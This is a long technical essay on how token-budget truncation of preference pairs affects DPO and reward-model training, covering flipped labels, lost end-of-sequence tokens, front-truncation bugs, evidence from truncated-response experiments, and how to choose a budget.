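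Truncation can also make a label wrong. Suppose the 700-token response starts with a substitution that doesn't work, then switches at token 450 to a method that solves the problem. The 424 tokens left after truncation contain only the failed attempt. The 300-token response may take a better approach and make a mistake only in its last line. The label was right for the full texts, but after truncation it favors the failed attempt.

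A developer could estimate how often this happens by having a judge model compare the truncated texts. If the judge prefers the chosen fragment in 60% of pairs and the rejected one in 40%, up to 40% of the labels are wrong for the text the model trains on. Hugging Face offers a "robust" version of the DPO loss for datasets with flipped labels. The developer sets the probability of a flip, which must be at least 0 and less than 0.5.

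That setting suits truncation poorly because it applies one probability to the entire dataset, while truncation damages only the overlong pairs. If the remaining text has nothing to do with the label, the label is effectively random. That corresponds to a probability of 0.5, at which no correction can recover the preference.

Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that when a response is cut off at the length limit, training can penalize the model for correct tokens before the cut. DAPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, leaves these responses out of the loss for that reason.

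### When only one response loses its EOS

In the example with 700 and 300 tokens, truncation also changes what the model learns about stopping. Write the log-ratio of a single token as ℓ. The margin of the truncated pair is then

$$m = \beta\left(\sum_{t=1}^{424} \ell_t^{\,\text{chosen}} - \sum_{t=1}^{300} \ell_t^{\,\text{rejected}}\right)$$

The last term of the second sum is the rejected response's EOS. In the full pair, the first sum would run to 700 and end with the chosen response's EOS. Training on the full pair makes the model more likely to stop at the end of the chosen response and less likely to stop at the end of the rejected one. Training on the truncated pair has only the second effect, because the chosen response's EOS has been cut.

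The effect depends on which response loses its EOS:

| EOS tokens left in the pair | Chosen EOS | Rejected EOS |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Raised | Lowered |
| Only the rejected one | No signal | Lowered |
| Only the chosen one | Raised | No signal |
| Neither | No signal | No signal |

Chosen responses are usually longer, so truncation should remove their EOS token more often. Suppose that out of 1,000 overlong pairs, 600 lose only the chosen EOS, 250 lose only the rejected one and 150 lose both. Then 600 pairs lower the probability of stopping, because only the rejected response still has its EOS, while 250 raise it.

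The strength of the push depends on *p*, the probability the model gives the rejected response's EOS. A language model computes a raw number for each possible next token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The gradient on the EOS logit is βσ(−*m*)(1 − *p*). At the start of training, with β at 0.1, this is 0.0025 if *p* is 0.95 and 0.025 if *p* is 0.5. The push therefore grows as the EOS becomes less likely, until the margin is large enough to weaken it.

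All of this concerns stopping after one particular rejected response. Whether the model also becomes less likely to stop elsewhere depends on how it generalizes. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) studies DPO on a "bag-of-words" model, which has one parameter for each token and ignores word order. DPO moves this model's probability towards the tokens that most distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one.

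In such a model, the gradient for a token is proportional to its count in the chosen response minus its count in the rejected one. For the EOS token, the difference is 1 − 1 = 0 in a full pair and 0 − 1 = −1 if only the chosen response has lost it. Each pair of the second kind would therefore make the model less likely to stop at every position. A real language model can distinguish contexts, so the effect should be weaker, but the theory can't predict by how much.

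Ordinary fine-tuning on single demonstrations doesn't have this imbalance, because a truncated demonstration contains no information about when to stop, while a truncated pair can keep one response's EOS and lose the other's. In the online discussion *eos token is truncated when max_length is shorter than the total input*, a user fine-tuning a Qwen model asked whether the lost EOS needed fixing. The reply was that it shouldn't matter as long as the model still learns to predict the actual next token, although dropping whole messages would be safest. That seems right if only a minority of examples are truncated.

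### Evidence on models that fail to stop

Models need to see the EOS in training to learn when to stop. In *Learning to generate EOS tokens*, vwxyzjn reported that some models fine-tuned with Hugging Face's software never learned to stop because the software hadn't added an EOS to the examples. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* warns that the EOS can also be lost when developers use it as the padding token, as many do. The loss ignores padding, so it ignores the EOS too, and the resulting models often keep writing summaries without stopping.

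*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) attributes a similar failure to the loss. Its model had continued pretraining on documents correctly separated by EOS tokens, but the loss skipped those tokens, so the model had them in its context but was never trained to predict them. On reasoning problems, it would keep generating text after its answer, and in about 60% of these cases the extra text began with the token that marks a new web page.

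*Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026) found much the same in models that write medical reports. Models gave the EOS little probability where the reference report ended unless they were trained on it, which produced a clear peak there. Too much weight on the EOS made reports end too early.

In all these cases, the EOS signal was missing completely. The closest parallel to a one-sided signal comes from distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) examines a student and teacher that end their responses with different tokens. Whenever the student stopped with its own token, training made that token less likely, because the teacher would have used another. The student gave the teacher's token a probability of about 10⁻¹¹, so it almost never produced that token and training had almost no chance to reinforce it. As a result, the student's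 responses became longer.

*Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning run in which responses grew uncontrollably long. The end-of-sequence (EOS) token had no distinct reward, while almost every other token earned a reward of zero or more. Giving the whole reward at the EOS token solved the problem, but it also removed the incentive to add tokens, so we can't tell from this result how much the EOS token itself mattered.

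For DPO, the most relevant measurements come from Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TD-DPO*. They trained models to respond to autistic children in therapy without going along with the children's mistakes. At the point where the reference response ended, the DPO model gave the EOS a substantially lower probability than the model it had started from. Its outputs were also longer and more repetitive:

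| | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average output (tokens) | 9.54 | 17.76 |
| Outputs of 30 tokens or more | 2.20% | 10.44% |
| Repeated four-token sequences | 0.98% | 4.13% |

Truncation is unlikely to have weakened stopping here, because the training responses averaged only 13 to 16 characters, with about 400 characters of context. DPO can evidently weaken stopping even when both responses end with an EOS token.

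A further experiment suggests that the rejected response is involved. Lai and colleagues halved the weight of the tokens that the rejected response shared with the chosen one and doubled the weight of its other tokens, and the average output fell to 7.75 tokens. The same change to the chosen response left the average at 17.16. This fits the idea that DPO does harm by lowering the probability of tokens that both responses need, but they didn't test the end-of-sequence (EOS) token separately.

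*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a related problem, in which including formatting tokens such as the EOS in the DPO loss could make the model repeat itself at the end of a response or stop abruptly. Meta's team suspected this happened because DPO tries to raise and lower the probability of the same token at once, so they excluded these tokens from the loss for both responses. That would also remove the imbalance caused by truncation, because the loss would no longer raise or lower the probability of the EOS. The model would then have to learn when to stop from other training.

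*One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports a case in which outputs grew longer even though the preference pairs should have encouraged stopping. The developers converted a model to read and write single bytes, then used DPO to train it not to repeat itself. Every chosen response had stopped on its own, while a rejected one could have hit the output limit and so had no EOS, the reverse of the usual imbalance. After DPO, the share of bad responses fell from 11.9% to 7.7%. But on a set of 300 math problems, the average output grew from 1,198 to 3,681 tokens and accuracy dropped from 97.7% to 80.7%. The loss used length normalization and the pairs differed in many other ways, so this result doesn't refute the derivation, but it does show that other effects can outweigh the EOS.

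Losing the EOS token from both responses may be fairly harmless. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) cut both responses in each pair at the same position and reported that the DPO model could still write full responses. The model had presumably learned to stop in earlier training, and the truncated pairs provided little training signal against stopping.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a missing EOS in DPO. A direct test would train two models on the same truncated pairs. For one model, the loss would exclude the rejected response's EOS whenever truncation has removed the chosen response's EOS. Comparing how often each model reaches the output limit would show whether the imbalance matters in practice.

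### What a reward model reads in unfinished text

A reward model takes its score from the last token, so truncation changes where it reads the score.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* also reports reward model scores at positions before the EOS. In one summary ending "leave me alone?", the model's output was −4.63 at "leave", −3.93 at "me", −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the EOS. Scores before the EOS were almost always negative across the models and responses the researchers checked. The loss trained only the score at the EOS, so the earlier scores have no defined meaning. If they were valid, the gap of 5.28 between "leave" and the EOS would give the complete summary a 99.5% chance of being preferred to the same summary cut off at "leave".

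A reward model trained on complete responses may therefore score a truncated one far too low. Training on truncated pairs creates a different problem. In the example with 700 and 300 tokens, the model scores the chosen response mid-sentence and the rejected one at its EOS. If most truncated pairs look like this, the model can rank them correctly by giving a higher score to any text that doesn't end with an EOS. It would then reward responses for being unfinished. This is also a derivation, and the scores in that reproduction can't confirm it because the summaries had at most 169 tokens and fit within the limit.

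PPO implementations often replace the reward model's score with a fixed low one when a generated response has no EOS. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* uses −1, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) uses a large negative number such as −10. This penalty makes sense when the model wrote the response itself, because the model can learn to finish sooner. The penalty also stops PPO from exploiting a reward model that favors unfinished text, but it doesn't correct the reward model, which someone may also use to rank responses or label new pairs.

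Another option is to put an EOS at the end of the truncated text. In the discussion of *Remove truncation_mode from DPO* (albertvillanova, 2026), a developer of Hugging Face's library noted that OpenRLHF, a similar library, forces the last token to be an EOS after truncation. In our example, the chosen response would become its first 423 tokens followed by an EOS. The reward model could then compute both scores at the kind of token it was trained on, and a missing EOS would no longer show which response was chosen.

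Adding an EOS to a truncated chosen response would train the reward model to score a response that breaks off mid-sentence above a complete one. DPO would raise the probability of that EOS, and an added supervised loss would do so even more directly, so both would train the language model to stop mid-sentence. If the rejected response were the truncated one, DPO would instead discourage abrupt endings, which is more useful, although the original response didn't end abruptly. In both cases, the added EOS restores a training signal about stopping, but at the cut rather than where the response originally ended.

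### When the prompt leaves no room

If the prompt has 1,100 tokens, it fills the whole budget and no response tokens remain. Both sums in the DPO margin are empty, so both implicit rewards are 0, the loss is 0.693 and the gradient is zero. A reward model computes both scores at the same token of the same prompt, so its loss and gradient are the same as DPO's. An added supervised loss has no response tokens to train on either, unlike with the identical proofs.

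Truncation that removes every response token can also cause numerical errors. A loss that averages over response tokens then divides zero by zero, which gives NaN ("not a number") unless the code handles this case.

A prompt of 1,020 tokens is hardly better, since it leaves four tokens for each response. Two answers that both begin "Here is an example" would probably be identical after truncation. The problem is most likely in long conversations, where all the earlier turns count as part of the prompt, and in tasks such as summarizing a long document. For models that also process images, Hugging Face warns that truncation may remove some image tokens and cause errors.

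### Cutting from the front

Software can also keep the end of a sequence and remove its beginning. In our example, the prompt and the 700-token response have 1,300 tokens, so the software removes the first 276 tokens of the prompt. The prompt and the 300-token response have only 900, so they stay whole. Both responses keep their EOS and all of their text.

However, the two responses no longer share a prompt. If the prompt begins with an instruction to answer in French, the model sees that instruction before the rejected response but not before the chosen one, and the chosen response now looks like French for no reason. The mismatch also undermines the derivation of DPO, because the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt, here called *c*, no longer cancels. With a shortened prompt *x′* on one side, the true margin is

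$$\big[\hat r(x', y_w) + c(x')\big] - \big[\hat r(x, y_l) + c(x)\big]$$

The loss leaves out *c*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*), which is generally not zero. If a response alone is longer than 1,024 tokens, truncation removes the whole prompt and the beginning of the response.

Padding can make the loss much worse. *keep_end can cause NaNs in output logs*, by jdebaer, describes a bug in version 0.16.0 of TRL. The software adds padding to the right of the shorter sequences in a batch until all have the same length. This version added the padding first and then kept only the last 1,024 positions. If the longest sequence in the batch had 2,000 tokens, our 900-token sequence would have 1,100 padding tokens after it. The last 1,024 positions would all be padding, so the prompt and rejected response would be lost. The 1,300-token sequence would keep only the last 324 tokens of the chosen response.

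jdebaer noticed the problem because the log showed NaN where the average logits should have been. The loss itself gave no warning. The summed log-probability of an empty response was 0, a valid number, and the software passed it on to the loss function. If the same happened with the reference model, the rejected response's implicit reward would be 0 at every step, and DPO would simply raise the probability of whatever was left of the chosen response. If the chosen response were the empty one, DPO would only push the rejected response down.

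This is one user's report, and no developer replied to it. Hugging Face now requires custom data-preparation code to truncate sequences before padding them, which avoids the bug. It also plans to remove the option to cut from the front.

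## How much of a response training needs

*Shallow Preference Signals* shortened every response in several preference datasets and found that a model trained on only the first halves usually learned about as much as one trained on whole responses. If truncation usually removed the reason for a label, the model trained on halves should have learned much less. The paper concludes that the difference between a better and a worse response tends to appear early.

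Their example is the question of which number is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9. The good response opens with "9.9 is greater than 9.11", the bad one opens with the reverse, and both then compare digits to support their answer. The first sentence is enough to tell which response is better. But if a response compared the digits first and answered last, the same truncation would remove its answer, so the result may depend heavily on the kind of data.

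### Training on shortened responses

The researchers used three datasets: Skywork, UltraFeedback and one from the RLHFlow project. They cut both responses in every pair to the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of their tokens. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model on each version and tested it on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Random guessing would get 50%.

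Language models had written the responses in these datasets, and writing one token at a time might itself push the differences towards the start. The researchers therefore repeated the test on SHP, a dataset with human-written responses and human preferences. These are the overall RewardBench scores, in percent:

| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
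| Skywork | 75.85 | 75.88 | 76.35 | 70.00 | 69.92 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91 | 73.27 | 71.94 | 70.18 | 63.55 |
| RLHFlow | 65.96 | 72.16 | 69.71 | 62.44 | 55.62 |
| SHP (human-written) | 70.08 | 70.56 | 69.89 | 68.82 | 67.12 |

Removing half of each response lowered only the UltraFeedback score, and by less than a point. Removing three quarters lowered scores by 3 to 10 points. The SHP score fell the least, and SHP's responses were written by people, so the way language models write can't fully explain why training on truncated responses works.

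A second experiment used separate reward models for the four qualities that UltraFeedback rates: helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Average accuracy was 88% with full responses, 87% with the first 40%, 79.5% with the first 20% and 70.5% with the first 10%. With a tenth of the text, the models kept about half of their advantage over guessing.

For DPO, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the Skywork pairs and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as the judge. The length-controlled win rate estimates what the result would be if the compared answers were equally long:

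| | Before DPO | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate | 21.45% | 24.90% | 25.19% | 24.85% | 23.51% | 21.13% |
| Plain win rate | 22.37% | 23.92% | 24.15% | 23.57% | 23.43% | 20.96% |

Training on the first half of each response again worked as well as training on the whole response, but training on only the first quarter left the model slightly worse than no training.

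The small differences in this table mean little. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 24% has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, and the researchers report no error bars. The data therefore can't show that half-responses are better than full ones. Full training raised the length-controlled win rate by only 3.45 points, so a loss of a third of that gain would probably go undetected.

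### What the totals hide

RewardBench divides its pairs into four categories. Chat-Hard contains deliberately difficult chat comparisons, and Reasoning covers math and code. Cutting the training responses in half changed the category scores as follows, in points:

| Training data | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −7.6 | +0.7 | −1.5 | +7.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.5 | +4.0 | +2.2 | −1.5 |
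| RLHFlow | −2.5 | +0.4 | −1.1 | +23.9 |
| SHP | −1.3 | +3.1 | +1.4 | −0.9 |

The Skywork total hardly changed because a large loss in Chat, from 80.7% to 73.2%, offset a large gain in Reasoning. When training used a quarter of each response, the Chat score was 59.8%, not far above guessing. A developer training this reward model for a chatbot would have good reason to keep the full responses.

Reasoning also accounts for the entire rise on RLHFlow, where the average of the other three categories fell by about a point. A 24-point gain in Reasoning from deleting half of the training text is hard to believe as a general effect, particularly since the score barely changed on UltraFeedback and SHP. The model trained on full RLHFlow responses scored only 59.8% in Reasoning. Perhaps that run went badly, or perhaps the second halves of the responses taught the model something misleading about math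 and code. Several runs with different random seeds would help distinguish these explanations. The Skywork scores suggest that chance plays a large part, since Reasoning fell from 81.0% with 40% of each response to 70.6% with 33%, then rose to 74.5% with 25%.

The totals are also inconsistent with the category scores, because no fixed weighting of the four categories fits both the UltraFeedback and RLHFlow results. On UltraFeedback, the total fell by 0.64 points, although Reasoning was the only category to fall, by 1.5 points. Reasoning would have to make up at least 71% of the total to produce that drop. With the same weight, the RLHFlow total should have risen by at least 16 points, but it rose by 6.2.

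A plain average of the categories avoids this problem. For Skywork it gives 75.9% with full responses, 75.7% with half and 75.2% with 40%, so the small gain from truncation disappears. For UltraFeedback, the small loss at 50% becomes a gain of 1.5 points. On all four datasets, half of each response still does about as well as the whole on average, and a quarter does clearly worse.

### Percentage cuts and fixed budgets

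Training software doesn't normally cut responses by percentage. It applies a token budget, which leaves short responses alone and shortens long ones. For the earlier pair with a 600-token prompt, a 700-token chosen response and a 300-token rejected one, the two methods give different results:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Ratio of lengths | Original endings lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pair | 700 | 300 | 2.33 | Neither |
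| First 50% of each | 350 | 150 | 2.33 | Both |
| Budget of 1,024 tokens | 424 | 300 | 1.41 | Chosen only |

Cutting both responses in a pair by the same percentage preserves the ratio of their lengths. Apart from rounding, the longer response stays longer, so a rule that always picks it gets as many labels right as before. A reward model that relies on length can therefore learn to do so just as well from a quarter of each response. Some of the "early signal" in these experiments may be length, which could help explain why a tenth of an UltraFeedback response was enough for 70.5% accuracy. Comparing each reward model with the longer-response rule could have tested this, as could cutting both responses in a pair to the same number of tokens.

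The percentage cut also removes the original EOS from both responses, so the experiments don't test the imbalance that arises when a budget removes only the chosen response's EOS.

The responses were also quite short to begin with. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 269 tokens for chosen responses and 235 for rejected ones in a version of UltraFeedback, so half a response is about 135 or 118 tokens. A budget of 1,024 tokens wouldn't truncate a pair of this length unless the prompt was very long.

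The experiments shortened every response, so in one respect they were harsher than ordinary truncation. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer whose budget affects a few percent of chat pairs. But a fixed budget truncates only the longest pairs. If 5% of a dataset exceeds the budget and nearly all of those pairs are long programming tasks, the average score might hardly change even if the model learned nothing useful from them. *Shallow Preference Signals* has no experiment with a fixed budget, so it can't show that such a budget is harmless.

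### Where training changes the model

The researchers also looked for the early signal inside a trained model. Using 1,000 prompts, they compared a Llama 3 model that had been through several rounds of DPO with the same model before DPO. At every position in a response, they measured the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. The divergence is zero when the probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. It was highest for the first tokens and fell as the response went on.

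In a related test, the DPO model wrote the first tokens of each response and the earlier model wrote the rest. For the same total divergence, these responses scored higher on a reward model than responses produced by blending the two models' probabilities throughout. A good opening from the DPO model often seems to lead the earlier model to continue well.

However, later text may still be important even though the changes at later positions are small. Both models predict the next token from the same opening. If that opening has started a clear, numbered explanation, the earlier model may continue it in nearly the same way without any training. Alternatively, DPO may fail to learn from late tokens that matter. The published version of *Shallow Preference Signals* acknowledges that this limitation could explain the results of training on truncated data.

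In a third, more direct measurement of how much of the text matters, the researchers gave the finished DPO model only the beginning of each response and checked whether its implicit reward agreed with the label. Accuracy was already well above chance with a short opening, and it kept improving as the model saw more of the response. The same happened with SHP. The later text therefore helps to distinguish the responses, although much of the accuracy comes from the early text.

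Refusals are the clearest example of a response's opening deciding its outcome. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, and 96.1% of its responses began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they started the corresponding base model's responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, even though it had no safety training.

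They also compared the trained and base models token by token on harmful answers and found that the models diverged far more in the first few tokens than later. This is a weakness because a model that has learned little beyond how to open a refusal may continue a harmful answer once it has started one. Those models are old now, and newer training can also change later parts of the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe response. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression across three models was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after training in stages. The models trained in stages also better resisted attacks that supplied the start of a harmful answer.

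So the depth of the change depends partly on the training method, and a shallow change is poor evidence that the ends of responses contain nothing useful for training. *Shallow Preference Signals* draws a similar conclusion about its own work, describing training on truncated data as shallow alignment, which may improve benchmark scores while moving a model further from what people want.

### Why the signal can come early or late

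Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers a mathematical explanation. Take a score between 0 and 1 for how harmful a complete response is. After the first *t* tokens, the expected score over all the ways the model might continue is

$$h_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Harm}(y) \mid y_1, \dots, y_t\right]$$

Each new token may raise this expectation, lower it or leave it alone. Young calls the average squared change the harm information of that position:

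$$I_t = \mathbb{E}\left[(h_t - h_{t-1})^2\right], \qquad \sum_t I_t = \text{Var}(\text{Harm})$$

The second equation splits the total variation in harm across the positions. Young proves that the gradient of the expected harm at a position is at most a constant times the square root of *I_t*. Once the earlier tokens determine whether a response is harmful, *I_t* is zero and so is the gradient. If the first few tokens usually determine this, training gets little signal to change the later ones.

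Young applies this to harm, but the definitions work for any score between 0 and 1, such as whether a proof is correct. Suppose half of a model's proofs are correct, so the variance is 0.25. If the opening reveals the method, and one method succeeds 80% of the time and the other 20%, the opening moves the expected score by 0.3 either way. It contributes 0.3² = 0.09, or 36% of the variance, and the tokens that carry out the method contribute the other 64%. If both methods succeed equally often and correctness depends entirely on one calculation at token 430, that token contributes 100% of the variance, and cutting the response at token 424 removes that entire contribution.

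This makes the findings on half-responses less surprising. The opening of a chat answer may show whether the response interprets the question correctly, what tone it takes and how well informed it is, whereas the first lines of a calculation may show almost nothing about whether the last line is right.

The theory describes training on the model's own responses to reduce expected harm. Young includes DPO because it comes from a similar objective, but the DPO loss on a fixed pair still acts on tokens after the outcome is settled. The theorem is therefore a better guide to which parts of a response contain useful information than to what DPO does with each token.

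*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, by Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, explains shallow safety training differently. They argue that training token by token produces stronger gradients at early positions and leaves learning at later ones incomplete. An earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), applies the argument to DPO as well. Young's explanation implies that a model has little to learn from the late tokens of a refusal. If Bach, Nguyen and colleagues are right, the model could learn something from those tokens but learns it poorly, so good results with truncated data would partly reflect a weakness of the training.

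### Answers decided late

The two responses in a preference pair may have equally good openings if one goes wrong only at the end. A model that reasons step by step usually gives its answer last. A program can be correct until its final line returns the wrong value, and an AI agent can find the right file, make the right change and then save it to the wrong place.

A rejected response to a math question may contain correct facts and calculations, and ordinary DPO lowers their probability along with that of the mistake. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving each rejected token a weight between 0 and 1. It compares the gradient from that token with the gradients from chosen responses. If they point the same way, penalizing the token would undo some of what the model learns from the chosen responses, so the token gets a lower weight.

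The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model was trained on about 209,000 pairs and tested on 11 benchmarks in math, reasoning, code and question answering. Its average score was 39.86 before preference training, 41.02 after DPO and 41.99 after DPO with the weights. The weights raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 21.36 to 24.78, but lowered it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 33.26 to 29.76. Random weights with the same average did worse, so the results depend on which tokens are penalized as well as on the size of the penalty.

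This is evidence that a few tokens can decide a pair, but it doesn't establish that those tokens come late in the response. Step-DPO, an earlier method that Dutulescu and colleagues describe, finds the first wrong step in a solution, keeps the correct steps before it as shared context, and trains on a correct and an incorrect continuation. The comparison therefore leaves out the opening of the solution, which is the part a percentage cut would keep.

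Even in chat data, the opening isn't always the part of a response that matters most. Huang and colleagues asked a model to judge which of two responses was better and recorded how much attention it gave each token when making that judgment. Models use attention to draw on earlier text, but it is only a rough guide to what influenced a decision. On average, the highest weights went to words that give a verdict or a negation, such as "True", "No" and "doesn". The first token also received a lot of attention, but models tend to attend to the first token whatever it is. Huang and colleagues read the openings and found mostly stock phrases of little importance, so they reduced the first token's weight to the average.

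They then used the attention weights in DPO. Llama 3 8B Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 60.8% on AlpacaEval, compared with 49.0% for ordinary DPO, but did slightly worse on ArenaHard, another chat benchmark. A different method, D²PO, gives earlier tokens more weight based only on their position. Huang and colleagues object that this ignores what the tokens mean. Their objection applies even more strongly to truncation, which gives every token after the cut a weight of zero.

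*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also sorts tokens by type instead of position. Using Anthropic's dialogue data, the researchers reduced responses to either their most frequent tokens or the rest, and measured how well a reward model's scores for the fragments matched the human labels. The less frequent tokens kept substantially more of the preference signal. Both kinds of fragment were incoherent, which limits the comparison with full responses, but the result suggests that informative words can appear anywhere in a response.

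A developer can look for late signals by repeating the implicit-reward test for each domain. The model scores the first 10%, 20% and so on of both responses, up to the full text, and the developer records how often the scores agree with the preference label. If accuracy levels off after 40% in chat but keeps rising until the end in code, the code pairs need their endings. The longer-response rule should serve as a baseline, because percentage cuts leave the longer response longer and so preserve any advantage from length. A flat curve is weaker evidence that the endings are unnecessary, since the model may have failed to learn from them. For math and code, the developer can also check the final answers and where the first mistake occurs.

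## Choosing a token budget and a rule for overlong pairs

A developer has to choose how many tokens to allow per sequence and what to do with pairs that exceed this limit, or the software's defaults will apply. It is better to base both choices on a second audit, which counts what each possible budget would remove and can be done without training a model.

### Counting what a budget removes

The first step is to convert every pair into the exact tokens the model will train on. A chat model's template wraps each turn in marker tokens and may add other text. The template used in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) adds a default system prompt, and a count of the raw text would miss those tokens in every sequence. The developer should also check that each response ends with an EOS token after this conversion.

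The developer then checks which of the problems described earlier would affect each pair at each possible budget. Two single-turn responses can become identical only if both are truncated, because only a complete response keeps its EOS token.

Here are invented counts for a dataset of 10,000 pairs, of which 7,000 are chat, 2,000 are programming tasks and 1,000 are summaries of documents:

| Effect on the pair | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
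|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both responses complete | 8,200 | 9,400 | 9,880 | 9,990 |
| Only the chosen one loses its EOS | 700 | 240 | 50 | 4 |
| Only the rejected one loses its EOS | 300 | 110 | 25 | 2 |
| Both lose their EOS but still differ | 500 | 170 | 30 | 3 |
| Both become identical | 60 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| No response left | 240 | 65 | 14 | 1 |

Counts of overlong pairs have to be broken down by domain, because a budget that looks reasonable overall can affect a large share of one domain. At a budget of 2,048 tokens, 600 pairs, or 6%, are too long. If 440 of those are programming tasks, 120 are summaries and 40 are chat, the budget affects 22% of the programming pairs, 12% of the summaries and 0.6% of the chat.

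Pairs that are nearly identical after truncation are also worth counting. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a filter that drops pairs whose responses have a text similarity of 0.90 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers applied it to complete responses, but it would work equally well on truncated ones.

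After computing the length percentiles, they set the token budget to the smallest power of two that would fit the longest sequence. If a few outliers would have forced a much larger budget, they removed the outliers instead. The 99th percentile of their preference data was about 1,300 tokens, and the budget was 2,048. They had an extra reason to avoid truncation, because their prompts used paired markers to separate levels of instructions, and losing a closing marker would have corrupted the model's input.

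### What a larger budget costs

Raising the token budget leaves the pairs intact, and its main drawbacks are higher memory use and longer training. *Deep-Reporter* (2026) used a budget of 20,480 tokens to train a 32-billion-parameter model to write long reports. Training ran on eight H100 GPUs, and memory use peaked at 73.2 GiB on each, close to the capacity of a standard H100. According to the paper, memory use was higher than in ordinary fine-tuning because DPO compares pairs, so the model must process two responses for every prompt.

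A smaller budget can save a lot of time. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that reducing the limit from 8,192 tokens to 2,048 made DPO nine times faster, while 87% of the responses remained complete. If the other 13% were too long, between 13% and 26% of pairs contain at least one overlong response, depending on how often both responses in a pair are too long.

A large token budget allows longer responses into a batch, and the shorter sequences are then padded to match the longest. Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage* explains that one long response can therefore increase the memory needed for a batch of short ones. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese and English models, describes padding every sequence to the full budget of 64K tokens, so that a 500-token sequence took up as much memory as one at the limit.

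Developers can save memory without shortening any sequences. Padding-free batching joins the sequences in a batch end to end instead of padding them to equal length. The software can also compute the reference model's log-probabilities once before training, so the reference model doesn't have to stay in memory. Liger Kernel, a set of more efficient GPU routines, reduces memory use by 60%, according to Hugging Face, but the DPO trainer can't currently combine it with precomputed reference probabilities.

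### What dropping removes

Dropping overlong pairs saves memory and avoids labels that no longer fit the truncated text. But it removes a much larger share of pairs from some kinds of task than from others. In the invented dataset, dropping at 2,048 tokens would remove more than a fifth of the programming pairs and hardly any chat pairs.

The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) provides the best evidence that dropping overlong pairs can be safe. The developers started from models already fine-tuned on long contexts, ran DPO only on samples shorter than 8,192 tokens, and observed no harm to long-context performance. However, 8,192 tokens is a generous limit, and long-context tests often measure how well a model uses a long prompt, which is a different skill from writing a good long answer.

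Dropping overlong pairs also changes the length gap. If only one response in a pair is too long, it must be the longer of the two. At 2,048 tokens, there are 350 such pairs, and the chosen response is longer in 240 of them (69%). If the chosen response is longer in 62% of the whole dataset, as in the earlier example, dropping these 350 pairs slightly reduces the bias toward length, but it also leaves the model with fewer comparisons that involve long answers.

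Some overlong responses are worth keeping because their length is the problem. In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, kalomaze argues that excluding samples for their length removes direct pressure against the unwanted behavior and makes training systematically different from deployment, where nobody filters the outputs. kalomaze also quotes documentation according to which even DAPO's best run did not exclude overlong responses. The argument is about reinforcement learning, but it applies to preference pairs in one case. If a rejected response is long because it repeats itself until it hits the output limit, dropping the pair removes an example of what the model should avoid. Truncating the response would be better, provided the repetition starts before the cut.

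Other filters can also remove many pairs from the same tasks, so the counts by domain need repeating after each filter. The LLM-jp-4 developers dropped pairs with a sequence over 64K tokens, pairs with too small a difference in judge scores, and pairs in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. For one math source, the 8-billion-parameter model ended up with 2,251 pairs written at low reasoning effort but only 478 at high effort. High effort could also have made the four sampled answers more alike in quality, so the token budget may have had little to do with this difference.

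### When to truncate or regenerate

Truncating at 2,048 tokens would keep all 600 overlong pairs in the example, but 80 would provide no preference signal because their responses would be identical or missing. Another 350 would have an EOS in only one response. Excluding the EOS from the loss, as the TeleChat developers did and Meta did for Llama 3, would remove that imbalance.

Truncation does the least harm when the openings of the two responses are enough to show which is better. That seems common in chat, where training on the first half of each response worked about as well on average as training on all of it. For programming tasks, a developer could have a judge model compare a few hundred pairs twice, once in full and once truncated. If the judge agrees with the labels 80% of the time on the full texts but 60% on the truncated ones, truncation has removed much of the text that justified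 the labels, and dropping the overlong pairs is safer than truncating them.

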